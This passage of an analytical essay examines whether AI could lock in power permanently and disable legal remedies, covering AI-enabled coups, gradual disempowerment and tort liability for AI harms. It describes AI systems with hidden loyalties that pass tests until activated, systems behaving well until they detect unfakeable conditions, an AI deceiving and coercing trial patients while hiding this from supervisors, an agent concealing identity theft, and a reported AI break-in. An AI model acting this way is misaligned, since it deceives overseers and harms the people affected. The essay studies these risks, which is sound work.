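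This step would remove the death of rulers as a cause of change, since the stored system does not age and needs no heir. How much that would matter is unclear. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer, apparently because most dictators lose power for other reasons.

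One of those reasons is that supporters can be disloyal. The leader who automated the benefits agency and the police replaced supporters with AI, but that removes this weakness only if the AI systems share the institution's goals. Getting AI systems to reliably pursue the goals people intend is known as the *alignment problem*, and nobody has solved it. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only an easier version. The systems would not need to be more capable than humans, and their values would only have to be close to the founders'. The institution could also use slow and expensive methods to check the systems, because it could ban any competing AI. If alignment fails altogether, they think AI systems with goals of their own would probably end up in charge.

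An institution with loyal staff could still lose to a stronger enemy. The argument makes the large assumption that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance, perhaps because most of the world's powers agreed to create it. Other states defeated Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years, but a world government would have no other states to defeat it.

To prevent revolt, the institution could assign an AI system to watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues estimated that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent at least roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses. That is nearly $90,000 a year per person, but the price of computing has fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade. They suspect that much less surveillance would be enough, provided that it stopped people from making weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power or escaping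 into space. Natural disasters would be a minor threat because AI systems do not catch diseases and could run on nuclear power if dust from an asteroid impact blocked the sun.

On these assumptions, the institution could last for millions and perhaps trillions of years, unless it met a powerful alien civilisation. Finnveden and colleagues think the arguments about preserving goals and defending the institution are solid, but they are less sure that the AI systems could be kept loyal.

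They discuss what is feasible and say little about how likely it is. They allow that almost nobody might want an institution that its own founders could not change, but they give one reason to expect lock-in eventually, which is that small chances add up. A society with a 1 percent chance per century of entering a permanent state has about a 63 percent chance of doing so within ten thousand years. This assumes the risk stays constant, though, and a society that understood the danger could try to reduce it.

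### Reasons for doubt

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. He names lock-in as one of the two weakest parts of that argument in *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*. He calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and says he is "far from confident" in his thinking. But he believes most of the argument holds without it, because this could still be the last century in which humans are the main force in world events.

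An institution's AI systems might not stay loyal, because a system that governs has to keep learning, and learning might change its values. Human values are mixed up with habits and intuitions, which shift with experience, and the same may be true of AI. Finnveden and colleagues reply that an institution could regularly reset its systems to an earlier, well-tested state. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original, give each a different summary of the facts, and follow the majority.

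Testing can miss a disloyal system, because the system could behave well until it saw something its testers were unable to fake, such as the factors of an enormous number. The institution might catch this by reading the system's internal computations, if researchers learn to do that reliably. As a last resort, the institution could forbid philosophy and new technology so that its systems never faced unfamiliar questions. But this would be safe only if it had already defeated all its rivals, since they could otherwise keep inventing new technology.

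Rival societies may well persist. Karnofsky thinks technology could do away with ageing, natural disasters and much of the disorder that limits governments today, but he is less sure that it would end competition between societies. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his paper, raised a similar objection, asking whether natural selection wouldn't keep changing the world if several immortal institutions with conflicting values fought each other.

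Karnofsky suggests that competition could end if the first country to develop very advanced AI gained the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months, if the major powers divided up the galaxy, or if settlements in space were much easier to defend than to attack. MacAskill adds that two countries could build their military AI to obey a treaty, if each could verify the other's systems. These are guesses about technology that does not exist yet. Continued competition would not necessarily keep the future open, because Karnofsky thinks it could fill the galaxy with beings that do little except strive for resources. If that outcome became predictable, it would count as lock-in even though nobody had chosen it.

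In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, much as electricity did. Organisations must rearrange their work before they get much from a new invention, and they move most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, legislatures and courts would have time to adapt.

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect far less time. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI able to do research would probably produce a century of technological progress in under a decade. They illustrate the problem by imagining the twentieth century at ten times its actual speed, with the Cuban Missile Crisis lasting 31 hours and President Kennedy having 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

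The pace that matters most for lock-in is how fast armies, police forces and ministries hand their work to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that most organisations will be cautious, but a leader who distrusts the generals has a reason to hurry, as in the AI-enabled coups that Forethought describes. Slow adoption would give people more time to notice and resist, but lock-in would still be feasible. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could start out stable enough to survive a few decades and become more stable as the technology improved.

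### Weaker forms of persistence

MacAskill now puts less weight on the extreme cases that much of this debate concerns. He sees no clear line between lock-in and strong path dependence, because nobody can say exactly how much uncertainty has to disappear before an outcome counts as locked in. He prefers to ask which events could easily have gone differently and will affect how good the future is for a large part of civilisation's existence. For example, the United States or China might come to dominate the world after advanced AI arrives. The winner's system of government could change many times afterwards, and the world might still be better or worse for very long periods than if the other country had won. MacAskill estimates that about a third of the variance in how good the future could be will disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. He is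 not confident that the events he has in mind will happen.

MacAskill also describes how temporary power might become permanent through what he calls *lock-in escape velocity*. Suppose the leaders of a world government can very probably stay in power for ten years. They use that time to secure another twenty, then use the twenty to secure forty. This implies that their rule could become irreversible long before anyone has the technology for permanent rule.

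The process fails if any stage fails. If the leaders had a 90 percent chance of success at each stage, they would have about a 35 percent chance of completing ten stages, which would keep them in power for just over ten thousand years. To last much longer, they would need better odds at each stage than at the one before. Orbán won four elections in a row and used each term to make the next victory easier, but he still needed voters, as well as officials and soldiers who would carry out his orders. When he lost the voters' support, the officials and soldiers did not keep him in office.

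## The argument that entrenchment would disable legal remedies

The officials and soldiers who let Orbán lose an election are also the people who make court orders work. Many catastrophic-risk advocates fear that AI could replace them, and conclude that some protection has to come before the harm. Their argument has five steps:

1. A remedy needs a judge whom the wrongdoer does not control, and people who will carry out the judgment.
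2. Courts have no force of their own, so they depend on officials, police, soldiers and the public.
3. Advanced AI could allow whoever holds power to do without these people.
4. After that, nobody whom the power-holder wronged could recover anything.
5. Protection against this harm must therefore be in place beforehand.

Few people would dispute the first step, that a legal remedy works only if the judge is independent and the losing side obeys. The other steps need more support.

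### Courts have no force of their own

In *Federalist* No. 78 (1788), Alexander Hamilton wrote that the judiciary has "neither force nor will, but merely judgment", and needs the executive's help to make its judgments effective. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the National Guard to keep nine black students out of a Little Rock high school that a federal court had ordered to admit them. President Eisenhower had to send paratroopers to get them in. The US marshals who normally enforce federal court orders also work for the executive branch, so enforcement is weakest when a court rules against the president's administration.

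The second Trump administration has tested this weakness. In its first 15 months, district judges ruled that it was violating an order in at least 31 lawsuits, about one in eight of those in which a court had at least temporarily blocked its actions, according to an Associated Press review of court records (Thanawala, 2026, *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power*). Legal scholars and former judges could recall at most a few violations during the full term of any other recent administration.

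Officials eventually backed down in about a third of the 31 cases. In 15 of the 31, a higher court allowed the disputed policy, limited what the judge could do about the disobedience, or both. The White House says it complies with lawful rulings and that higher courts have overturned unlawful ones. But a party normally has to obey an order until a court suspends it, so winning an appeal does not mean the government complied in the meantime.

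The largest systematic count of violated court orders covers immigration detention. People in custody can file a habeas corpus petition, which asks a judge to decide whether their detention is lawful. *1,444 Cases* (Pompilio, 2026) reported in December that judges had documented violations of their orders in that many immigration cases since January 2025. The count comes from the legal publication Lawfare. Its staff used Anthropic's Claude to help search court records, then checked each case themselves to confirm that a judge had found a violation, according to Lawfare's *Tracking Government Non-Compliance in Habeas Corpus Cases*. Some violations are minor, such as a filing that arrived a few hours late. In others, the government deported people against a judge's order or kept them locked up after a judge had ordered their release.

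*Tracking the Historic Rise of Habeas Cases Filed by Detained Immigrants* (Talbot, Rebala and Astudillo, 2026) reports that immigrants filed 100,793 habeas cases between January 2025 and December 1, 2026. Lawfare's count is about 1.4 percent of that total, but this percentage doesn't measure how often the government disobeys court orders, because many petitions never led to an order it could break and Lawfare has certainly missed some violations. When a judge made the Justice Department report its own violations in New Jersey, many did not appear in the case records, as *The Situation* (Pompilio and Wittes, 2026) points out. Pompilio and Wittes want the federal courts to start collecting data on violations.

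The government's compliance with court orders also varied by place. It was far worse in Minnesota than elsewhere, partly because the federal prosecutors' office there could not keep up with its cases. In Chicago, the government released people when judges told it to. *These Judges Take Months to Decide If Immigrants Have Been Unlawfully Detained* (Astudillo, 2026) reports that most judges nationally have ruled against the government in habeas cases and the detainees have gone free. In parts of Mississippi and Louisiana, judges usually took three months or more to rule, and some detainees asked to be deported rather than wait.

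Much of the disobedience is evasive, because the government still wants to look obedient. Just Security's *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025) lists 26 cases by November 2025 in which courts raised concerns about noncompliance. In one, the disaster agency FEMA continued an indefinite funding freeze under another name. In another, a judge called the government's reading of an injunction "contrived".

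Courts have struggled to punish even more serious defiance. In March 2025, the administration sent more than 100 Venezuelan men to a prison in El Salvador despite a judge's order. Eighteen months later, an appeals court was still considering whether a judge could investigate officials for criminal contempt, according to *Appeals court poised to allow contempt probe of DHS deportation flights* (News From The States, 2026). In September 2026, a Trump-appointed judge also held the administration in contempt over another deportation (Lotz, 2026, *Trump-appointed judge again holds admin in contempt over deportation*).

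Pressure on individuals has worked better. Judges in Minnesota got the government to comply by calling witnesses, and they compiled a list of the orders it had violated, according to Just Security. In March 2025 the government deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia to El Salvador, although an immigration judge had forbidden it. A Justice Department lawyer admitted in court that the deportation was a mistake. The government put the lawyer on leave, but in June it brought Abrego Garcia back to face criminal charges.

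The US government still usually obeys court orders, though less reliably than before 2025. Courts rely on individuals who have to testify, sign statements and risk punishment, so the courts' power depends on the government needing those people.

### How AI could end the dependence

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three developments that could make this pressure useless.

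The simplest is a workforce of AI systems loyal to one leader, like the one that ignored the judge's order to restart the disabled woman's payments. Mature democracies rarely have coups, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too. A leader would not need to automate the whole army to change this, since some coups have needed only a few battalions when other forces stayed out. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country under threat rushes to buy robot soldiers and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first.

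Forethought also asks what an AI system should do when authorities disagree about what is legal. The American cases show how hard this could be, because the government has generally argued that it was complying. A robot that refused only plainly illegal orders might accept a strained reading of an injunction, especially if a very capable AI lawyer had written the justification.

AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. They would appear to serve the public and obey the law while secretly working for one person, and they could pass every test until that person needed them. Courts cannot issue orders about a loyalty that nobody has detected. Researchers have already trained models to hide their goals, though in April 2025 Forethought considered this deception basic and easy to discover. The risk would grow if AI took over AI research, because a chief executive could then insert a hidden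 loyalty without any engineer noticing, and outside auditors might have weaker AI than the company they were checking.

Even if governments and armies kept their human staff, a few people might gain exclusive access to AI far more capable than anyone else's. Forethought expects developers to withhold their most dangerous systems from the public for safety reasons, while executives and heads of state might demand to use them without monitoring. With these systems, they could secretly build weapons or hack an army's equipment. They could also search a constitution for loopholes and sue selected opponents before judges who had much weaker AI or none.

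All of this requires far more advanced AI than existed when Forethought wrote, and the effect on remedies also depends on whom the AI obeys. AI officials that put court orders first would strengthen remedies. They would restart the woman's payments as soon as the judge ruled, and overwork would not make them miss deadlines. Forethought does not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default, and thinks there will probably be pressure to make them follow the law.

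That pressure has had limited results so far. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) notes that obeying the law is not among the "hard constraints" in the document that guides Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's chief executive has said that all AI models could in principle be required to share an opening section of such a document, which would take precedence over everything else. Kolt suggests that this section could require them to follow the law. AI could therefore end rulers' dependence on people who listen to judges, but only if developers and governments build it that way or fail to prevent it.

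### A slower route without a coup

Remedies could also stop working without anyone seizing power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states serve people fairly well because people influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because both need human workers. For over a century, about 60 percent of US economic output has gone to pay for labour. If AI did the work instead, a state could fund itself by taxing AI profits and would have little reason to give its citizens political influence.

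Competition would drive this change, because companies that insisted on human oversight would lose business to companies that did not. The winners could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) expects elites to lose their reasons for supporting public education or a basic income once a country's wealth and military power no longer depend on its population.

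The courts might stay open, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that humans could become unable to understand the law, and so unable to take part in the legal system themselves. If AI rewrote the rules for disability benefits every night, the woman who lost her payments could still sue, but neither she nor the judge would understand the rules. They would have to trust an AI system to explain them, perhaps one from the company that runs the benefits agency.

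Hadshar described a similar future in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025. Elections would continue, but parties would use biased AI systems run by big technology companies to select candidates. Nobody would have a job, so candidates would compete to offer the best state handouts, and voters might accept this because they were getting richer. A few oligarchs would decide foreign policy and investment. Hadshar doubts that checks and balances that evolved over centuries, at human speed, would work on organisations with vast AI workforces. She also thinks that journalists and judges may need AI to keep up with events, and its biases could affect what they notice.

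*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two accounts of gradual disempowerment, observes that such accounts explicitly or implicitly assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The paper is right that this is a large assumption. The link between work and political power is also uncertain. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Oil wealth has made many governments less accountable to their citizens, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one. These examples are only partly reassuring, because every society so far has depended on human labour. Even Norway needs human soldiers, police and civil servants.

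Gradual disempowerment would give courts more time to respond than a coup would, but if every company and ministry had acted lawfully, people who had lost their influence would have nobody to sue.

### Punishing challengers before they reach a court

A government could also keep its courts running but stop people from reaching them. At present the authorities detect and punish only some offences, because they have limited staff. Kolt considers what would happen if AI could detect even the most minor ones. People who wanted to challenge an unjust law might face penalties before they could put their case to a judge. For example, a woman organising a lawsuit against the police might lose her driving licence, then her business permit, for trivial offences that she really had committed. She could contest each penalty, but that might leave her without the time or money for the lawsuit.

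Strict enforcement sometimes helps challengers. Connecticut once banned the use of contraceptives but rarely prosecuted anyone, so in 1961 the US Supreme Court declined to rule on the ban. The state then arrested two people who had opened a birth control clinic, and in 1965 the court struck down the ban for married couples. A law that troubles everyone also turns some voters against it. The greater danger is a government that detects every offence but punishes only its opponents. Forethought points out that governments have many legal powers they lack the staff to use, and that cheap AI labour would let leaders use them selectively.

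### Which remedies would fail first

Which remedies failed first would depend partly on who had become entrenched. A government would probably begin by ignoring orders against itself, such as an order to release a prisoner. It might leave other cases alone, such as a lawsuit against a builder over a leaking roof. The German lawyer Ernst Fraenkel, who practised in Berlin until 1938, described in *The Dual State* (1941) how courts under the Nazis kept settling ordinary business disputes while the regime ignored the law in political matters.

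An AI developer could pay damages easily, so compensation might be the last remedy to disappear. The developer would have more reason to resist orders to disclose its activities or break it up. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, draws on the European Commission adviser Paul Nemitz, who says that trade secrecy laws often protect technology companies from public scrutiny and that the companies can move between countries more easily than regulators can. Carvalho thinks AI companies could also punish countries by denying them access to critical systems, much like a national strike. A judge might hesitate to shut down a company's models if hospitals and banks could not operate without them.

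AI systems that had escaped human control would be harder still to bring to court. Veitch argues that AI is already creating a form of power that is neither legal nor illegal, since AI systems are not legal persons and the threat of punishment does not motivate them. This overstates the present difficulty, because the companies that run AI systems are legal persons and a court can order them to switch a system off. Such an order would fail if the company could no longer carry it out, and Kolt warns that disabling systems more capable than humans may become impossible in practice. Victims could then still seek damages from the company, if it survived and had money.

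### Whether later claimants would recover nothing

Past dictatorships have not done what the fourth step of the argument describes. Argentina's military ruled from 1976 to 1983, and in 1985 a civilian court convicted five of its leaders. Foreign courts have sometimes acted before a dictatorship ended. In 2022, while Bashar al-Assad still ruled Syria, a German court convicted a former Syrian intelligence officer of crimes against humanity.

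Victims could get justice in these cases because the regime had ended or did not control the whole world. Only something close to lock-in would deny a remedy to every later claimant. A regime that lasted fifty years would leave most of its victims without a remedy, but their grandchildren might still recover stolen property or see officials stand trial. Such a regime is more likely than permanent rule and bad enough to justify some protection in advance. It does not justify as much protection as permanent rule would, so anyone who wants drastic preventive powers must also defend the claim about permanence.

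### Safeguards that a leader could remove

A leader who can ignore courts could presumably also abolish a safeguard. Forethought concedes this but gives several reasons why its proposals would still help. A government needs a company's agreement to change the terms on which that company supplies AI. If a leader tried to stop sharing control over AI, other powerful people would lose influence and might resist. A leader would also find it harder to justify removing a safeguard that has few drawbacks. Finally, many leaders might seize power only if it were easy, so safeguards could prevent most attempts even if a determined leader could remove them.

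The argument about contracts is weak on its own, because a company would normally enforce its terms by suing, which wouldn't work against a customer that ignores judges. Forethought rightly puts more weight on terms that the company enforces technically, for instance by training its models to refuse. Even then, a government might threaten the company's executives until they gave way.

The argument about opportunity is more convincing. A leader who had to remove several safeguards would need time, and the attempt would warn courts, voters and soldiers while they could still respond. But a safeguard can also help one potential usurper by restraining another. Hadshar told Qureshi that audits for hidden loyalties might prevent a company from staging a coup, but might also stop a well-meaning company from secretly keeping the ability to disable AI that a government was abusing.

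### Why AI would change anything about coups

Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. If courts could not stop those, it may seem that AI would not reduce the protection courts provide against coups, and that the argument would also justify severe restrictions on any army.

Courts have occasionally influenced governments installed by the military, as in Fiji in 2001. That year the country's Court of Appeal ruled that the constitution was still in force, although the military had tried to abolish it in 2000. The government accepted the ruling and held elections. In 2009 the court ruled that the government of Frank Bainimarama, the army commander who had seized power in 2006, was unlawful. The next day the president abolished the constitution and dismissed the judges. The court could not force the army to obey either ruling, and the first took effect because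 the army chose to accept it.

Ordinary people have also helped stop coups. In 1920, a general strike helped defeat the Kapp Putsch in Germany within days. Forethought warns that a ruler with AI workers might replace the strikers. AI could therefore remove the human resistance that has sometimes defeated coups and sometimes made court rulings effective.

There is also precedent for limiting armies in advance. The US Constitution prevents Congress from funding the army for more than two years at a time, so that no president can keep one indefinitely without the consent of elected representatives. The argument supports similar limits on who can command military AI, but it does not show that every AI system needs them.

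### Lawsuits as protection against entrenchment

A different reply, from digital rights advocates, is that redress might prevent entrenchment. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) suggest that rights violations can erode democracy, and that a damaged democracy might then be too poorly coordinated to deal with existential threats. They consider this about as plausible a route to the collapse of civilisation as AI that pursues the wrong goals. On this view, a lawsuit over a benefit wrongly taken away also protects the country, because it keeps officials used to obeying judges.

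Loi and colleagues only sketch this chain, and they acknowledge that their argument needs empirical research. The cases in earlier sections provide mixed evidence. Orbán's removal of Hungary's chief justice violated one man's rights and also helped entrench the government. Robodebt harmed hundreds of thousands of people, but Australian democracy survived it, and a public inquiry exposed what officials had done.

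The American evidence is also unsettled. JoAnna Suriani of Protect Democracy, a group that tracks noncompliance and is suing the administration, told Thanawala that the danger is "that this gets normalized." Officials who have ignored a judge's order to release an immigrant may find it easier to ignore one about an election. The fear is reasonable, but nobody has measured how often ignoring one order leads officials to ignore another.

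Lawsuits would probably help most against a leader who openly replaced officials with loyal AI. The officials could sue over their dismissal, and a judge could demand to see the AI systems' instructions. Lawsuits would help less against AI with a hidden loyalty, which might have no victims until a coup began, so some protection would have to be in place beforehand and not depend on a victim's complaint. But courts that can still make a government obey are part of that protection, and giving officials preventive powers that courts could not review would make entrenchment easier.

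## When paying for harm afterwards protects too little

Courts can fail to prevent harm even when every official obeys them. The threat of damages deters a company less if victims might not sue or the company could not afford to pay. In the 1970s and 1980s, economists worked out when this weakens deterrence and what irreversible harm adds to the problem, thinking mostly of accidents and environmental damage. They treat a lawsuit as an incentive to avoid causing harm. Rights advocates also value much that this leaves out, such as making a government answer the person it wronged.

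### Liability or regulation

Most countries use both lawsuits and safety rules. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four considerations for choosing between them: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

A company usually knows its product better than a regulator does. Under liability, it can use that knowledge to choose its precautions, whereas a regulator has to write one rule for companies whose risks it cannot tell apart. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) showed mathematically that the best single rule suits a company of average risk, so safer companies spend too much on precautions and more dangerous ones spend too little. Sometimes the regulator knows more. An AI developer understands its model better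 than any agency does, but a government may know more about which weapons terrorists are trying to build.

Liability is often cheaper to run than inspection, because courts hear only the cases people bring, while inspectors must be paid even in years when nothing goes wrong. A large claim can still be expensive to administer. In the Robodebt settlement, A$60 million was set aside for the cost of distributing the money.

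The other two considerations favour regulation when the harm is very large or hard to trace. Shavell points out that even a big firm can do more damage than it can pay for, and that people made ill by pollution may never find out where it came from. In 1984, he thought the law broadly reflected these considerations, since it left ordinary accidents mainly to lawsuits and directly regulated serious hazards to health and the environment.

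### The injurer's calculation

In Shavell's model, a firm chooses how much to spend on care, *x*, so as to minimise

*x* + *q* · *p*(*x*) · min(*h*, *y*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident, which falls as the firm spends more, and *h* is the harm an accident would do. The firm's assets are *y*, and *q* is the chance that a court holds it liable after an accident. The last term is the smaller of *h* and *y* because a firm cannot pay more than it has. Society would want the firm to minimise *x* + *p*(*x*) · *h*, which counts the full harm of every accident.

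For example, a precaution costs 3 (in millions of dollars, say) and cuts the chance of a harm of 1,000 from 10 percent to 5 percent. The expected harm falls from 100 to 50, so society gains 50 for an outlay of 3. But a firm with assets of 50 and a 50 percent chance of liability expects to pay 2.5 without the precaution and 1.25 with it. Spending 3 would save it only 1.25, so it does nothing. Other firms facing the same choice would behave differently:

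| What the firm could pay | Chance of liability | What the precaution saves the firm | Does it spend the 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 100% | 50 | Yes |
| 1,000 or more | 50% | 25 | Yes |
| 50 | 100% | 2.5 | No |
| 50 | 50% | 1.25 | No |
| Any amount | 0% | 0 | No |

A firm that could pay the full 1,000 would take the precaution even if courts held it liable only 7 times in 100, so courts that catch few injurers can still deter a rich firm. They can also make up for the injurers they miss by awarding more than the harm, for instance double the harm if half of all injurers escape. Lock-in sets *q* to zero, as in the last row. Taking the precaution then saves the firm nothing in expected damages, however rich it is and whatever multiple of the harm courts would award.

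Lawyers call someone who could not pay the full damages *judgment-proof*. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions in losses, but the utility would lose only its assets, so it might build a plant that is not worth the risk and spend too little on making it safe.

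A judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy liability insurance. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 could cause an accident costing $100,000. Seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would go towards the $70,000 that this person would never have had to pay without insurance. Insurance also improves safety only if the insurer can check how careful the customer is. Otherwise, the customer may take less care than before, because the insurer now pays for accidents.

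A firm's incentive to take precautions also depends on the legal standard. Under *strict liability* a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under a *negligence* rule it pays only if it was careless. Suppose the firm with assets of 50 knew that a court would hold it liable whenever the rule required it. Under strict liability the precaution would save the firm 2.5, which is less than the 3 it costs. Under a negligence rule that required the precaution, spending 3 would free the firm from liability and save it 5, so it would take the precaution. A negligence rule therefore gives a judgment-proof firm a stronger incentive, provided that the court knows which precautions to require.

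In Shavell's model, it is usually best to combine liability with regulation. A minimum standard binds everyone, and the threat of lawsuits gives the more dangerous firms a reason to exceed it. But if firms are unlikely enough to pay for harm, liability adds nothing to what regulation achieves.

That result partly supports the catastrophic-risk advocates' case for acting beforehand. The model assumes that firms obey the regulator and that the regulator wants to reduce harm, but a head of state who planned to seize power with AI might be in charge of the regulator.

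### What an AI company could pay

The largest AI companies do not look judgment-proof. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand. Its initial public offering in November 2026 valued it at more than $1.4 trillion, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. Such a company could pay for a very bad accident, so the threat of damages should influence what it does.

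If a catastrophe cost $1 trillion, however, Anthropic's money would cover about an eighth of it, and the company's market value depends on future profits that investors would no longer expect. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, so its suppliers might compete with the victims for whatever was left.

Anthropic has warned investors that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The warning appears in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law required before the share sale and which the company filed on October 26. Anthropic also says its present policies "may not provide sufficient coverage",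 as quoted in Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026).

Companies list every danger they can think of in these filings, partly to stop shareholders from later accusing them of hiding one, so the warning is not a forecast. But much smaller losses have already exceeded companies' insurance cover. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) notes that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors. Semafor reported that OpenAI had perhaps $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks when it had raised $60 billion from investors. According to EconoFact, one reason cover is limited is that insurers have little reliable data on AI incidents from which to predict losses.

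### The dispute over AI lawsuits

Advocates of AI safety disagree about how much to rely on lawsuits. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) argues that tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, should play a subsidiary role. The paper accepts that tort law already covers some serious accidents. For instance, researchers might test a new model by asking it to write a computer worm, which then escapes and damages millions of machines. If the company had been careless in containing the worm, it might well have to pay.

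Van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that victims will always be able to prove that AI harmed them. If a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank password, for example, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Judges also sometimes limit liability for enormous harms because they think full liability would be unfair, and no court can take more from a company than it has. Most cases settle before a judge rules, so the law may develop more slowly than the technology. Damages also deter only companies that recognise the danger, and van der Merwe and colleagues worry that the developers most eager to release a powerful model will be the ones that most underestimate its risks.

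They would prefer regulation to lawsuits if they had to choose, but they want both. Courts in fifty states are harder for an industry to lobby than one federal agency, and the prospect of paying damages can push a company to do more than the rules require. Lawsuits would also be a stopgap until Congress passes such rules.

Gabriel Weil wants to reverse these priorities. The developer of a dangerous system keeps the profits while other people bear much of the risk. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that liability corrects this directly by making the developer pay. Regulators, by contrast, would have to tell companies how to make advanced AI safe, which nobody yet knows. Weil proposes strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages for near misses.

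The case for strict liability is that courts judge negligence narrowly. After a road accident, a judge asks whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) expects judges to ask whether an AI company followed standard safety practices, but not whether it should have built that kind of system. Under strict liability, a company must pay for the harm it causes whether or not it was negligent, so it has a reason to consider both questions and to look for precautions that no regulator has thought of.

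Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill along these lines. Suppose someone tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities and hides this from its user. Under existing law, the victims would have to prove that the developer failed to take a specific precaution that would have prevented the theft. Under the bill, the original developer would have to pay if neither the user nor any company that had modified the model could reasonably have foreseen the theft.

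Strict liability does little if the developer cannot pay, which is partly why Weil would also make insurance compulsory. The required cover would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could release a system only if it found insurance it could afford or had enough capital to insure itself. Weil admits that this is partly regulation. In effect, insurers would decide who gets a licence. Although insurers are also unelected, this might reassure people who distrust officials' discretion.

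Whether insurers would make AI safer depends on Shavell's condition that they can check how careful their customers are. The cybersecurity insurance market took about twenty years to mature and never developed the means of verification that would have let insurers make customers take more care, as well as charge them premiums, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. An employee of an AI insurance firm, writing for the research institute LawAI, leaves open whether insurers will spread good safety practices or merely help their clients avoid liability.

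If no insurer can cover a trillion-dollar loss, requiring developers to insure against one would in effect ban any system that might cause it. Requiring less cover would let developers continue, but they would have no cover for the worst outcomes.

### Damages for near misses

Punitive damages are meant to deal with those outcomes. Weil accepts that nobody could collect damages after a large enough catastrophe, because the company would be bankrupt or the courts would no longer function. He would instead make companies pay when a smaller accident showed that they had been running the larger risk.

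In Weil's example, a company uses an AI system to recruit patients for a trial of a risky drug. When too few people volunteer, the system deceives and coerces others into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred patients suffer $100,000 of harm each, so ordinary damages total $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying such a deceptive system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each patient would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

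US law would have to change for a court to award this. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which patients could seldom prove against an AI developer. The award would also be 200 times the compensatory damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that due process rarely allows punitive damages of ten or more times the compensatory damages. Weil thinks state courts could make some of these changes, and that legislatures could act sooner and more clearly.

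The jury would also need to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened. If it put the chance at 0.02 percent, the punitive damages would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil (2025) argues that liability works even when people disagree deeply about the dangers of AI, because courts deal only with injuries that have occurred. That is true of ordinary damages, but jurors setting damages for a near miss would face the same disagreement. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same estimate before they have seen the system fail. Better estimates might help both juries and regulators. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes that the US government ask insurers to price hypothetical AI disasters, as it already does with terrorist attacks.

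A more basic difficulty is that Weil's $2 billion award covers the whole risk only if a near miss is certain to occur and reach a court. If only one deployment in ten led to such a case, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, and the award would have to be $20 billion to make up the difference. If only one in a thousand did, the award would have to be $2 trillion, about fifteen times what Anthropic has on hand, and the developer would again be judgment-proof.

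Weil concedes that the scheme works badly if such warnings are unlikely, but he sees no strong reason to think they are. He also concedes that the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents might do less to prevent large ones. A developer could then avoid most lawsuits while still running much of the risk of a large accident.

### Seizures of power that give no warning

Weil may well be right about AI systems that misbehave on their own. In July 2026, an OpenAI system broke into another AI company. This is the kind of incident he has in mind, since it had an identifiable victim and suggested that worse could happen. Heavy damages in such cases would give developers a reason to find out why their systems misbehave, and would make it less likely that AI systems take power themselves, which is one route to lock-in.

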